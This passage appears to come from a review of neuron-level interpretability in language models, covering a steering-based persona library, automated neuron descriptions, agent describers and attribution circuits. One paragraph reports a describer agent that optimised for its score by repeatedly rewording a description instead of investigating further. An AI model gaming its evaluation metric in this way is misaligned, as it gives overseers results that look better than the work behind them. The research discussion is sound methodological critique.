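### The retry rule and the results

The model writes up to 160 tokens, always choosing the most probable next token. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 then reads the reply alongside the model's normal answer. It assigns a category, names and describes the persona if there is one, and rates weirdness and coherence from 0 to 10. If the reply is incoherent, the tool tries again at the next strength down. The library keeps the coherent reply produced at the highest strength.

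Testing the 884,736 combinations of neuron and direction took 1,891,603 replies. Each combination allows at most three retries, so at least 38% of the combinations must have failed at the top strength, which is consistent with Liu's breaking points.

About 3.9% of the final replies (34,220) identified the speaker as someone or something other than an AI. Another 4.0% (35,074) were off topic. The remaining 92% included normal introductions, altered versions of the assistant and repetitive text. So a push of this size on a random neuron usually doesn't give Qwen a new identity, though browsing a gallery sorted by weirdness can make such changes seem more common.

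One merit of the retry rule is that it stops at the first coherent reply instead of continuing until a persona appears. But if the model claims to be a virus at 1.25, the tool never checks whether it would do so at 0.5, so the library doesn't record how small a push is enough. Liu studied one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that makes the model multiply when the prompt asks it to add. The switch happened at a push of about 0.31 times the stream's length, which is below the library's range.

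The site also charts the share of personas in each layer. If one layer's replies mostly settled at a strength of 1.25 and another's at 0.5, the chart partly compares strengths rather than layers. Breaking the counts down by strength would fix this.

Choosing the most probable token removes deliberate randomness, but the rounding differences between batches described earlier remain. Under strong pushes, about a third of replies changed when only the batch changed. The project reran 580 clear personas in three batch layouts, and 536 of them (92%) reproduced. The site doesn't define "reproduced", but it presumably means the identity stayed the same even if the wording didn't. The vaguer personas among the 34,220 may well be less stable.

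### Does the neuron ever do this by itself?

Suppose a search through a large corpus finds that the highest activation of the neuron in the worked example is 8. On that token, the neuron adds a vector of length 4, a tenth of the stream's length. The library's pushes would then be 5 to 12.5 times as large as the neuron's own maximum contribution. The 8 is invented, and the library's method doesn't measure the real figure. Breen warns that strong pushes can produce behaviour "outside naturally occurring activation ranges."

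Liu's measurements suggest that the gap is usually wide. Even neurons Liu selected for their influence on a behaviour mostly had a cosine near zero with the unpushed stream. The two exceptions Liu names had cosines of 0.36 and 0.24, while the library's weakest push produces about 0.45. Liu's figures are typical values, though, and a neuron's cosine could be much higher on a rare token.

The timing is unnatural too. Tigges and colleagues describe neurons as sparse, meaning that their activity matters mostly on a small share of tokens. Breen's version adds the vector at every token of the prompt and the reply, and the Qwen formula has no condition limiting it to certain tokens.

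One of the two directions may also be one in which the neuron doesn't normally activate. The "John" neuron that Shone and Dunlap describe works through negative activations, so forcing it up would reverse its normal effect. The library treats both directions alike, and a reader can't tell from the reply which one is normal for the neuron.

In some models, a neuron couldn't reach these values. Liu found that Gemma's rescaling of the MLP output keeps a single neuron from raising the cosine above 0.19, however large its activation. A tool that adds the vector directly to the residual stream skips the rescaling and can raise the cosine much higher.

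The smallpox reply still shows that adding a large amount of this vector makes the later layers produce text about smallpox. As with any successful steer, it isn't evidence that a smallpox persona is stored in layer 7, or that neuron 271 affects how Qwen normally represents its identity.

### Random vectors of the same size

The library's most serious gap is that it has no control using random vectors. If random vectors of the same length also made Qwen claim a new identity 3.9% of the time, we would learn only about the effects of large disturbances from the personas, and nothing about neurons.

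Some evidence suggests that random vectors would do less. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) steered OLMo-3 toward traits such as sycophancy and compared each vector with random and shuffled controls. At five checkpoints, with three random seeds each, both controls had effects near zero, while the real vector's effect was 3 to 10 times as large. Still, the controls lowered the sycophancy score in 8 of 10 cases, while the real vector raised it by 42.5 points.

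But that experiment tested whether a random push moves the model toward one named trait. The library counts any identity, which is a much easier criterion to meet. A random vector that has no effect on sycophancy might still make the model say it is a lighthouse keeper.

The number of attempts also matters. A commenter on *do we need sparsity afterall*, a LessWrong post about patching single neurons, objected that one would expect to find a few with large effects "even if neurons were random", especially after sorting them by influence. The top of a list of 884,736 attempts sorted by weirdness would look remarkable in almost any case, so the control has to compare rates.

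Such a control could use 1,000 random vectors in each layer, scaled to the same length and tested with the same retry rule and judge. It would need only 36,000 cases, about 4% as many as the original project. If the true rate were near 3.9%, the estimate would be accurate to about 0.2 percentage points overall and 1.2 points within a layer.

Fully random vectors are a weak control, so a second control set should be random mixtures of the neuron output vectors from one layer. These mixtures stay in the part of the space that neurons write to. If they produced as many personas as single neurons did, the personas would depend on that part of the space rather than on individual neurons. Single neurons would probably produce more specific personas than either control, because training shaped each output vector to be useful to later layers, but this needs measuring.

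### What one question can show

Many of the library's personas may really be topics that appear as characters because the model was asked "Who are you?", which is usually answered with "I am". Suppose neuron 271 simply pushes the model toward the subject of smallpox. When asked who it is, the model could naturally answer "I am a smallpox virus". When asked for a dinner recipe, it might start writing about vaccination. The off-topic replies, which are about as common as the personas, would be cases where the model wrote only about the topic and didn't say who it was.

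A few other questions would distinguish the two readings. If the neuron changes who the model claims to be, the model should still give a recipe when asked for one, but in a different voice. If the neuron adds a topic, the recipe should mention smallpox, and the model may still call itself Qwen unless the wording of the question pushes it to say otherwise.

Breen has taken a step in this direction with Talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained only on text from before 1931. The project began with 400 random neurons, ten from each of 40 layers, and then searched the more promising layers. It includes replies to two alternative prompts for selected candidates, and an unsteered reply with every batch. The personas include a water-hen and an Egyptian sin-cleanser.

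Talkie also shows why the unsteered replies are necessary. It doesn't usually call itself an AI and normally answers as a person of its time, so it might have replied as a historical character even without the push. Breen therefore cautions that counting personas doesn't measure an effect. Qwen is better suited to the experiment because it introduces itself consistently, which makes any change easy to spot.

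Adding prompts helps only if the experimenter doesn't pick them for their results. Benson's *These neurons control territorial claims* steers 14 single neurons in Qwen3.5-4B and maps which country the model assigns each region to. The page has ten example prompts, "chosen to make the neuron's influence visible." They show that an effect exists, but not how often it occurs or whether the neuron also changes answers unrelated to territory, so they can't fully support the word "control" in the title.

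### What the labels are worth

The site acknowledges that no person has checked Haiku's labels. Readers can judge any single reply by reading it, but the lack of checking matters a lot for the totals because personas are rare. If Haiku wrongly labeled 1% of the other 850,000 replies as personas, that would create about 8,500 false ones, a quarter of the reported number. Any personas Haiku missed would make the count too low.

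The tool also uses the judge's coherence ratings to choose which reply enters the library. If Haiku wrongly rates a playful reply as incoherent, the tool retries at a lower strength and may keep an ordinary introduction instead. Relabelling the final replies wouldn't correct this, because the error affects which replies are in the library. According to Breen, the exact judge prompt isn't available, so outsiders can't reproduce the original judging.

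Two people could each label 400 random replies from the persona category and 400 from the rest, without seeing Haiku's labels. Their disagreements with Haiku would give an error rate for each group. The second sample would need to be larger to estimate missed personas well, because even a small miss rate in that group would mean thousands of missed replies. They could also check the coherence ratings on a smaller sample of the rejected first attempts.

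Having an agent pick the highlights adds a further problem of selection bias. Breen ran a larger search over 5,984 more combinations of neuron and direction and 813 pairs of neurons, and OpenAI's Codex chose 42 discoveries from the results for surprise, specificity and readability. Those 42 are entertaining, but they are the least representative replies in the collection. Breen includes every pair trial and every failed rerun in the download, so others can work out how rare the striking cases were.

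### Following up the smallpox neuron

A proper study of neuron 271 would start by collecting ordinary passages that activate it, separately for positive and negative activations. The researcher would have to rely mainly on these passages because the neuron is in layer 7 of 36, and the J-lens is unreliable in the first third of the model. If the passages with the strongest positive activations are about smallpox, or epidemics more broadly, the forced reply reflects something the neuron does naturally. If they are about something unrelated, the reply probably comes from overloading the later layers.

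The passages would also provide the neuron's largest natural activation, which is missing. The researcher could then raise the neuron only to that value and ask "Who are you?" again, along with perhaps twenty other questions. It would be a striking result if the persona still appeared. More likely, Qwen would answer as Qwen again. It would then be worth finding the strength at which its answer starts to change and comparing that with the strength at which random vectors start to change it.

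The last step is ablation, which sets the neuron's activation to zero. If the neuron contributes to what the model writes about smallpox, ablating it on texts about smallpox should lower the probability of the relevant words more than ablating a comparable neuron does. Ablating it while the model introduces itself would show whether it matters there too, though there is no particular reason to think it does.

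Doing all this for 34,220 personas would be a lot of work, but a random sample of 300 would be enough to estimate what share match their neurons' natural activity. If the share is high, the library is a quick way to look up what neurons mean. If it is low, starting from natural passages and output vectors is safer, as Shone and Dunlap did when they chose neurons for steering.

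## How well can AI agents describe what a neuron does?

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an expert took about 3.6 minutes to read a neuron's passages and describe it, not counting the time to collect the passages. At that pace, one person working full time would need nearly 14 years to describe one pole of every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B. Language models can write the descriptions for a few cents per neuron, but someone still has to check whether they are right, and half a million descriptions are too many for anyone to check by reading.

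### Describe, predict, score

The usual solution is to test whether a description lets a reader predict the neuron. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced this approach at OpenAI, and most later projects have built on it. An explainer model reads passages that strongly activate the neuron, with the activations marked, and writes a description. A second model, the simulator, gets only the description and some new passages. It predicts the neuron's activation on every token, on a scale from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between the predictions p and the real activations a:

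score = Σ(p − p̄)(a − ā) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² · Σ(a − ā)²),

where p̄ and ā are averages over all the tokens. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The simulator doesn't have to get the size of the activations right, only their pattern.

Choi and colleagues give the example of neuron 8,883 in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its top passages include "ABLE" in an English legal notice, "stabilito" in Italian and "наборов" in Russian. A candidate description that mentioned stability and reliability scored 0.08, one about tokens with certain capital letters scored 0.28, and one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Each description fits some of the passages, so a person skimming them might have accepted any of the three.

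OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of its 2019 model. According to OpenAI's summary of the project, just over 1,000 of the descriptions scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Choi and colleagues put the average score at 0.151. GPT-4 also did worse than people. Its scores improved when it generated possible counterexamples and revised its description after seeing how the neuron responded to them. Agents now do roughly the same thing at greater length.

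*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the same descriptions more strictly and found high error rates even among the ones GPT-4 was most confident in. It also intervened on the neurons to test whether each one carries the described concept and whether the model uses the concept there, and found little or no causal effect.

### Every neuron in Llama for $21,000

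Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with separate descriptions for each neuron's positive and negative activations. Listing the positive and negative examples separately makes some pairs easy to understand. For example, one neuron's strongest positive activations are on passages about the east (the eastern Sierra, east coast breweries), and its strongest negative activations are on passages about the Pacific Northwest.

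The team made three main changes to OpenAI's method. They marked the important tokens with double curly brackets, because listing a number beside every token had broken up the text. They had the explainer write 25 descriptions for each pole and kept the highest-scoring one. They also trained a small model as the simulator, because a large general-purpose one would have been too slow and expensive to score so many candidates. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model that the team had trained further on good descriptions, wrote the candidates for about $16,000. Scoring them cost another $5,000 in computing time, bringing the total to about $0.046 per neuron.

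On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for the expert's. The machine had an advantage because it made 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert, who was one of the researchers, wrote about three descriptions and could check their scores. The simulator had also learned from machine-written descriptions, so it may have been better at following that style. When Choi and colleagues repeated the test with a general-purpose simulator, the scores fell by more than a third, to 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the expert, and the gap narrowed, although the descriptions hadn't changed. A score therefore depends on the simulator as well as the description, so scores from projects with different simulators aren't comparable.

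### Broad descriptions and easy tests

The passages used for scoring matter just as much. Choi and colleagues tested each description on 20 passages that strongly activated the neuron and 5 random ones. The random passages were meant to penalise broad descriptions, but they penalise only extremely broad ones.

Suppose a neuron fires on "stop" only after "don't", and a test set of 2,000 tokens contains "don't stop" 20 times and no other use of "stop". The description "the word 'stop'" scores a perfect 1, even though it omits the condition that "don't" comes first. If 20 of the other tokens are replaced with "stop" in phrases such as "bus stop", the description is wrong half the time it predicts firing, but it still scores 0.70.

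EleutherAI, a research group that develops open-source tools, uses the same example to argue that simulation scoring favours recall over precision. Recall is the share of real firings that a description predicts, and precision is the share of predicted firings that are real. Choi and colleagues ran into the precision problem when they used their own database, where some "bible" neurons were active on texts unrelated to the Bible. They concluded that steering needs descriptions that also predict where a neuron doesn't fire.

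EleutherAI's library Delphi, written for SAE features, scores descriptions in two other ways. In detection, a judge model reads whole passages and decides which ones activate the feature. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens highlighted and decides whether those tokens activate the feature. Both tasks are simpler than predicting a number for every token. The scores still depend on the choice of contrasting passages, and random ones are easy to rule out.

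### Giving the describer tools

An agent can write the difficult contrasts itself. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026), the agent starts from a description of a feature and writes 12 texts that should activate it and 12 closely matched texts that shouldn't. It runs them through the model, checks where the description failed, and revises the description, usually for up to four or five rounds. For one SAE feature in a Gemma 2 model, the first description was about expressions of knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The tests showed that texts also had to be in informal French to activate the feature.

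If several quite different descriptions do equally well, the agent reports all of them and marks the feature as polysemantic. Another feature got two descriptions, one about code and equations and the other about scientific writing.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando ranked the original description and the revised ones on seven measures. A revised description came first for 64% of 1,600 features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79% of 300 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 83% of 60 with Claude 4 Sonnet. These percentages overstate the benefit of revision because each original was compared with as many as four revisions. If all five descriptions were equally good and their scores varied independently, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The revisions resemble each other, which lowers the chance rate toward 50%. The results for the two stronger models may reflect a real improvement, but these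 percentages alone can't show how large it is. A fairer test would compare the original with only the final revision, on texts the agent never used.

In a more critical study posted on the forum LessWrong, Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked Delphi's descriptions of 50 SAE features in Gemma-2-2B by hand and found problems with 19 of them. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Seven described the input when the feature was about predicting the next token. Three were unclear or too long, and two were simply wrong. One of these two described a feature as detecting "short substrings", when it detected tokens ending in "u".

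They then gave an agent roughly the tools a person has on Neuronpedia. The agent could look up strong and weak examples and the words a feature promotes, test new sentences, steer the model with the feature, and score its own description. Investigating a feature cost between $0.39 and $1.70, which is 8 to 37 times what Transluce paid per neuron. At those prices, investigating all of Llama-3.1-8B's neurons would cost between $180,000 and $780,000.

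The most useful tool tested a hypothesis with four kinds of text: sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that shouldn't, pairs of sentences that differed only in the element being tested, and sentences written to disprove the hypothesis. One feature responded to recorded evidence, though it had seemed to respond to the word "video". The agent's sentences about music videos did not activate it. In long runs the agent forgot its early findings, and its final descriptions improved when it saved those findings in a notebook and reread them before writing.

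Even so, the agent's descriptions scored slightly lower than Delphi's on the 27 features for which Parkhamchuk and Payne had a human description as well:

| Source of the description | Detection | Fuzzing | Average, including a text-similarity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi, without tools | 85.1% | 78.8% | 83.8% |
| Agent with tools | 80.9% | 76.5% | 81.6% |
| Human interpretability researchers | 58.0% | 58.9% | 67.6% |

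The human scores suggest that the test is flawed. For one feature, Delphi wrote "The phrase 'so far'" and scored 97.5% on detection. The human description, which gave the exact tokens in "so far" and "thus far" and included the "to" in "to date", scored 59%. People had looked at the weaker activations, which make up over 98% of the total and are much messier than the top ones, and had added qualifications to cover them. The longer descriptions were harder for the judge model to apply.

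Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that many SAE features have no clean one-sentence description, which would cap every method's score. This has some support, since even the best description averaged only 77% for features whose activations were spread over many different tokens, compared with 92% for features that mostly fired on one. But the test lowers people's scores for adding true details, so it can't show where the cap is, and the human scores are mostly evidence that the scoring is flawed.

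The agent also learned to optimize for the score. On one feature, it ran five rounds of tests covering four theories, then made 45 attempts at rewording the description to gain 2%, without more investigation. It rarely used steering, although Parkhamchuk and Payne had added that tool for features that are about output, which made up about 15% of those they examined. Steering results didn't raise the score. A simple script beat both Delphi and the agent without doing any investigating. It tried several strategies and kept the description that scored highest.

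The agent was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. Current models would probably keep track of a long investigation better, but they would have the same incentive to stop investigating and start rewording. One remedy is to hide the final score from the agent and show it only the results of its own tests. Choi and colleagues had a milder safeguard. They compared the human and automated descriptions on passages that had not been used to choose those descriptions.

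### One neuron, several descriptions

All of these methods produce one description by default, which suits a polysemantic neuron badly. A short phrase that covers both academic citations and Korean text will be too vague to predict anything. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronScope*, use several agents to split the description up. (The project is separate from the NeuronScope MCP Server described earlier.)

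The first agent reads top passages and writes long descriptions that include every pattern it notices. A second agent splits these into single conditions, each in its own sentence. The system then turns the sentences into vectors, groups those with similar meanings, and picks the most central sentence of each group. A third agent rewrites that sentence in up to five rounds, producing eight versions per round and keeping the one that scores best with a simulator.

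Liu and colleagues tested the method on 200 neurons in each of four layers in three models. The ranges below cover the four layers:

| Model | Separate meanings per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting raised the score by 0.05 to 0.10 in every layer. Some of this gain may be luck, because the system picks the best of up to 40 versions, apparently using the same passages that produce the reported score. When Choi and colleagues picked the best of 25 descriptions and retested them on new passages, the scores changed by 0.04 on average and often fell slightly. A loss of that size would cancel most of the gain in Llama but only part of it in the other two models. The experiment also doesn't show that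 splitting helps, since both columns of scores come after the split. Liu and colleagues compare their results with Transluce's single descriptions in only a handful of side-by-side examples.

The count of meanings is even less certain. The 200 neurons in each layer were the ones that fired most often, and a neuron that fires on many texts has more chances than a typical one to look polysemantic. The system also groups sentences that a language model wrote, not the texts that activate the neuron, so a wordy first description can produce extra meanings.

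Liu and colleagues' worked example, neuron 8,893 in layer 5 of Llama, has both problems. The first agent wrote three descriptions. The second agent split them into 16 conditions, which the grouping step reduced to six. Two of the six are about the "#" symbol, one is about the start of a comment line, and two are about faulty and unfinished code, so a reader might count only two or three meanings among these five. In its first description, the first agent wrote that the neuron responds strongly to words like "Calculate" and "Compute", but none of the final six conditions mentions calculation. The remaining condition is about oddly placed or empty double curly brackets, which are almost certainly the marks that the software put around important tokens and that the agent mistook for part of the text.

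Splitting can lose a good description, as it did for another neuron. Transluce's method had summarised the neuron as responding to the names of certain American cities, often near a mention of a university. The cities included Corvallis, Pullman, Stillwater and Orono, all of which are college towns. NeuronScope gave three descriptions instead: the token "Rolla" in any context, which covers only one town on Transluce's list; towns known for an institution or event; and any town in the world, which includes thousands that aren't on the list.

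Grouping the activating passages themselves and then describing each group would be safer. The number of groups would still depend on how similar two passages have to be, but an agent couldn't add a new meaning just by wording a description differently. The tool should also keep the passages that fit none of the groups, so users can see what the descriptions leave out.

### The Goodfire experiments

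The strongest results so far come from Tigges and colleagues (November 2026), who studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters in which each token passes through only some of the blocks of neurons. Research agents ran experiments on a neuron and wrote a description of it. Tigges and colleagues then tested the description by giving it to another model.

Given the description, a judge model could tell passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy, so the description captures something that separates those passages from most other text. OpenAI's early scores for neurons would suggest a much lower accuracy, though those scores measure something different.

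Doing well on a test against random text doesn't show that a description is precise. One of the neurons in the study responds to Colorado. Few random passages mention the American West, so the description "places in the western United States" would probably do almost as well as "Colorado". To tell the two apart, the test would need passages about Utah and Wyoming, and passages that mention Colorado without making the neuron fire. Any method that uses random text for contrast has this weakness, but agents that write their own test sentences could easily include the missing cases.

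The accuracy also means less in everyday use than in a test. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in 100 of 100,000 passages, and the judge is right 95% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't. The judge will find 95 of the 100 passages but also wrongly flag 4,995 others, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages will be correct. That wouldn't help someone use a description to predict where a rare neuron will fire. The error rate on random text could be much lower than 5%, and would be worth reporting separately.

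The second, harder test replaces the neuron's real activations with the judge's token-by-token predictions while the model runs. The model should work about as well as before if the predictions are good, and no better than with the neuron ablated if they are useless. In passages where the neuron was highly active, the predicted activations undid 73% of the ablation damage that could be undone. For example, if ablating a neuron added 100 units of prediction error and the best possible replacement in this set-up could remove only 90, undoing 73% would mean removing about 66.

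This measure has an advantage over correlation because it weights mistakes by their consequences. Predicting an activation of 3 instead of 5 barely affects the score if later layers ignore the difference on that token. But the restriction to high activity matters, because Tigges and colleagues found that agents can describe stronger activations more precisely. Parkhamchuk and Payne similarly found that the weak activations of SAE features were the messy ones. The restriction is a serious gap only if the model relies heavily on weak activations, and Tigges and colleagues argue from separate ablation experiments that it relies on them very little.

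In the third test, a model used the description to write new text, which made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. A description that was wrong about the neuron's main trigger would almost never lead to such text. The result is also better evidence about the neuron's natural role than the interventions in the Neuron Persona Library, which add a vector from outside, because the neuron responds to the text through its own input weights.

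It could still miss other triggers. The Colorado neuron also has a rare second use involving tornadoes, according to Tigges and colleagues, and a paragraph full of Colorado place names might score higher than any text in the corpus without revealing that use. Beating the corpus is also easier than it sounds once the main trigger is known, because ordinary text rarely packs so many triggers into a few lines. The result would be more informative if reported with the number of attempts and the scores of texts written from deliberately vaguer descriptions.

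In the LessWrong post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, published four days after the study, testingthewaters (2026) asked what texts the study had used. They argued that people want interpretability mainly for situations where a model does something unexpected, and that a description that works on familiar text may fail there. They suggested testing on gibberish, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. They also proposed that a description should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. OpenAI had similarly warned in 2023 that its descriptions recorded correlations and might do very badly on unusual texts. Neither point undermines the results on ordinary text, and since the descriptions are already written, rerunning the three tests on jailbreaks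 would be fairly easy.

### When a neuron fires and what it adds

A description that predicted a neuron's every activation could still leave out what the neuron does to the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences, but the same description would get a perfect score in either case.

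The 73% result has the same problem. When simulated activations replace real ones, the model still multiplies them by the neuron's real output vector, which determines the neuron's effect, so the description is only needed to predict when the neuron fires. A judge told that a neuron fires on full stops could undo nearly all of the damage without knowing whether the neuron is used for capitalisation or counting.

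Shone and Dunlap looked up the real "John" neuron in Transluce's database and found that its description, which covers what activates it, doesn't mention John. Transluce's method bases descriptions on the passages and doesn't use the output vector, so the description could have included the name only if the passages had made it obvious. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions cover "the what, not the how".

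Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, measured how often this matters. One of their features responds to phrases about bidding and competition, and promotes the word "war" and its translations. Neither the inputs nor the outputs are very informative alone, but together they suggest that the feature helps produce phrases like "bidding war" and "culture war".

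Descriptions were tested in two ways. In the first, a model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't, and the description passed if the first group had the higher average activation. In the second, the model under study was steered with the feature and, separately, with two random features. A judge then had to pick which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The steering strength was adjusted for each feature until it changed the model's next-token predictions by a fixed amount. This is fairer than steering with vectors of the same length, because some directions disturb a model far more than others.

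The experiment covered SAE features from three models and 2,560 neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 80 from each layer. Descriptions based on activating passages usually did better on the first test, while those based on output did better on the second, often by 15 to 30 percentage points. Transluce's descriptions of the Llama neurons had the best results of any method on the first test but did worse than the output-based descriptions on the second. For Gemma 2, combining the two kinds of description improved on the best single method by 6 to 10 points in both tests.

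The second test depends on steering, so it has the same weakness as the persona experiments. Ablating each neuron on its own passages would be a useful further check. The practical lesson is still well supported, and applying it takes very little compute, because listing the promoted words requires a single matrix multiplication per neuron.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found two ways of combining the evidence that worked. They either showed the explainer the passages and the words together or put the two finished descriptions one after the other. Having a language model summarise the separate descriptions in a single account gave worse results every time.

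## Which neurons produce a given answer?

Reading about neurons one page at a time is a slow way to explain an answer. Any of Llama-3.1-8B's 459,000 neurons could be involved in an odd answer, but most aren't. A tool has to start from the answer and work back to a short list of neurons.

Transluce built an early one, called Monitor, in October 2024. It used the neuron descriptions that Choi and colleagues had produced for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ranked the neurons that mattered on the current text, and grouped those with similar descriptions. A user could then turn a group up or down and have the model answer again. In the best-known demonstration, the model answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Monitor showed groups of neurons about the September 11 attacks and about Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:9. The model got the answer right when such neurons were switched off.

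The explanation is appealing, but an edit can easily flip the answer to a two-option question by accident. The edit may just bias the model toward the shorter number, in which case it would now rank 9.9 above 9.95. A proper test needs many pairs of numbers, with the longer one bigger in half of them. Grouping by description also limits what a user can find, because a neuron with a poor description ends up in the wrong group or in none.

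### Estimating an effect and measuring it

Ablation measures a neuron's effect directly, but testing every neuron this way is slow. A neuron can matter on one token of the prompt and not on another, so each combination of neuron and token would need its own run. For Llama-3.1-8B, a 20-token prompt has over 9 million such combinations.

Attribution estimates all of these effects at once. After running the model on the prompt, the tool works backward through it to get the gradient, which is the rate at which a chosen output changes as each activation changes. Then

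attribution = activation × ∂(output)/∂(activation).

Suppose a neuron has an activation of −3, and the score for "Austin" falls by 0.4 for every unit the activation rises. The attribution is −3 × −0.4 = 1.2, so the tool estimates that ablating the neuron would lower the score for "Austin" by 1.2. The estimate is exact if the slope is constant from −3 to 0. In a real model the slope changes, so it makes sense to use attribution to draw up the list and ablation to check it.

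The user also has to choose which output to measure, and this choice can reverse the result. In the Gemma-2-2B experiments in *do we need sparsity afterall*, ablating one neuron reduced the lead of "Austin" over "Dallas" by about 0.14 points but increased its lead over "Sacramento", so whether the neuron supports "Austin" depends on the alternative. The best output is usually a difference between two scores, such as "Austin" minus "Texas", since only differences affect which answer the model gives.

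### A circuit for grammar

A circuit is a small part of a model that accounts for one behaviour. For years, most researchers traced circuits through learned features because they assumed neurons were too messy. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested that assumption on subject-verb agreement, using the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

The model should continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have". Each sentence is paired with one that needs the other verb form, in this case "The secretary near the cars", which needs "has". The output is the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one. The formula uses the difference between a neuron's activations on the two sentences in place of its activation, so a neuron that responds equally to both sentences gets a score of zero. Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons on 300 pairs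 of sentences, kept the top ones, and tested them on 40 other pairs.

They ran two tests. In the faithfulness test, they set every neuron outside the circuit to its average value and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. With m for the preference,

faithfulness = (m(circuit only) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing)),

where "nothing" means that every neuron is at its average. If the whole model prefers the right verb by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3.65 and nothing by 0.5, faithfulness is 3.15/3.5, or 0.9. The completeness test does the reverse. It averages out the circuit, leaves everything else running, and puts the result into the same formula. The ideal score is 0, which means that the rest of the model can't do the job without the circuit.

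Arora and colleagues made the circuits small partly by representing the MLP with its neurons' activations. Earlier comparisons had usually used the entries of the MLP's output, which mix the contributions of all its neurons. Switching to activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

The other choice was to use a better gradient method, RelP, instead of the usual one, integrated gradients. Integrated gradients averages the gradient at several points between the two activations, ten in this study. Each point needs another backward pass, and the results can be noisy in deep models. RelP needs only one backward pass. The model runs forward as normal, but in the backward pass RelP treats three things as constants: the factor that rescales the residual stream, the attention patterns, and part of each neuron's SiLU function.

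A gated neuron then needs a correction because it multiplies two inputs. The neuron in the worked example has a gate input of 2 and an up input of −1.5. SiLU(2) is 2 × 0.88, and RelP holds the 0.88 fixed. The activation is 0.88 × 2 × −1.5, or −2.64. If both inputs grow by 1%, their product grows by about 2%, so multiplying each input by its plain gradient and adding the results gives −5.28, twice the real activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each such multiplication. Without the halving, a path through five gated neurons would get 32 times the correct credit.

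With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect scores on both tests (the paper's abstract rounds this to "≈ 10²"). A neuron used at two tokens is counted twice, so the number of distinct neurons may be lower. Neurons had performed somewhat worse than SAE features with integrated gradients, but matched them with RelP.

That is good evidence that neurons are a reasonable place to look for circuits, at least for grammar. It is weaker evidence about SAEs in general, because the comparison covers only one set of SAEs for Llama and one for Gemma 2, and on Gemma the neurons approached the SAEs' results without clearly matching them. RelP's advantage may not extend to every kind of circuit. On a separate benchmark for tracing circuits through whole attention heads and MLP layers, RelP averaged 0.08 (lower is better), the same as a simpler method that uses one ordinary gradient.

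Attribution can also find neurons that a search of descriptions would miss. Arora and colleagues traced 10,000 addition problems with numbers from 0 to 99. One neuron in layer 21 has a description about the word "and" before lists, but its negative pole had an average attribution of 2.40% when the sum ended in 1 and 0.04% when it didn't. Another neuron, for sums ending in 7, has a description about years. The description's examples, 2017 and 1797, both end in 7, but it doesn't connect that digit to addition.

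### From Dallas to Austin

A model could answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in two steps, by recalling that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It could also have memorised a direct link from Dallas to Austin. In 2025, Anthropic researchers used learned features to find signs of the two-step route in a Claude model. Arora and colleagues then looked for it among the neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

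The model's reply was prefilled with "Answer:" so that the next token would be the answer itself. The output traced was the sum of the five highest token scores, which requires no hypothesis about the answer. However, this sum also gives credit to neurons that raise all five candidates together, which on this prompt are "Austin", "Texas", "The", "Oklahoma" and "Dallas". Explaining why the model says "Austin" and not "Texas" would require tracing the difference between those two tokens' scores instead.

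There was no partner sentence here, so they multiplied each activation by its gradient and kept the neurons responsible for at least 0.5% of the total. They left out 12 neurons that had turned up in every dataset they traced, at many tokens. The result was 257 neurons for a single word, which is still far too many to study closely. Arora and colleagues then read the descriptions and picked 23 neurons by hand:

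| Group | Neurons | Layers | What some of them respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | 3–20 | The word in English, the word in several languages, Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | 0–21 | The word in several languages, statehood |
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17–23 | All four descriptions mention "capital" |
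| Say Austin | 3 | 30–31 | One responds to words ending in "un" |

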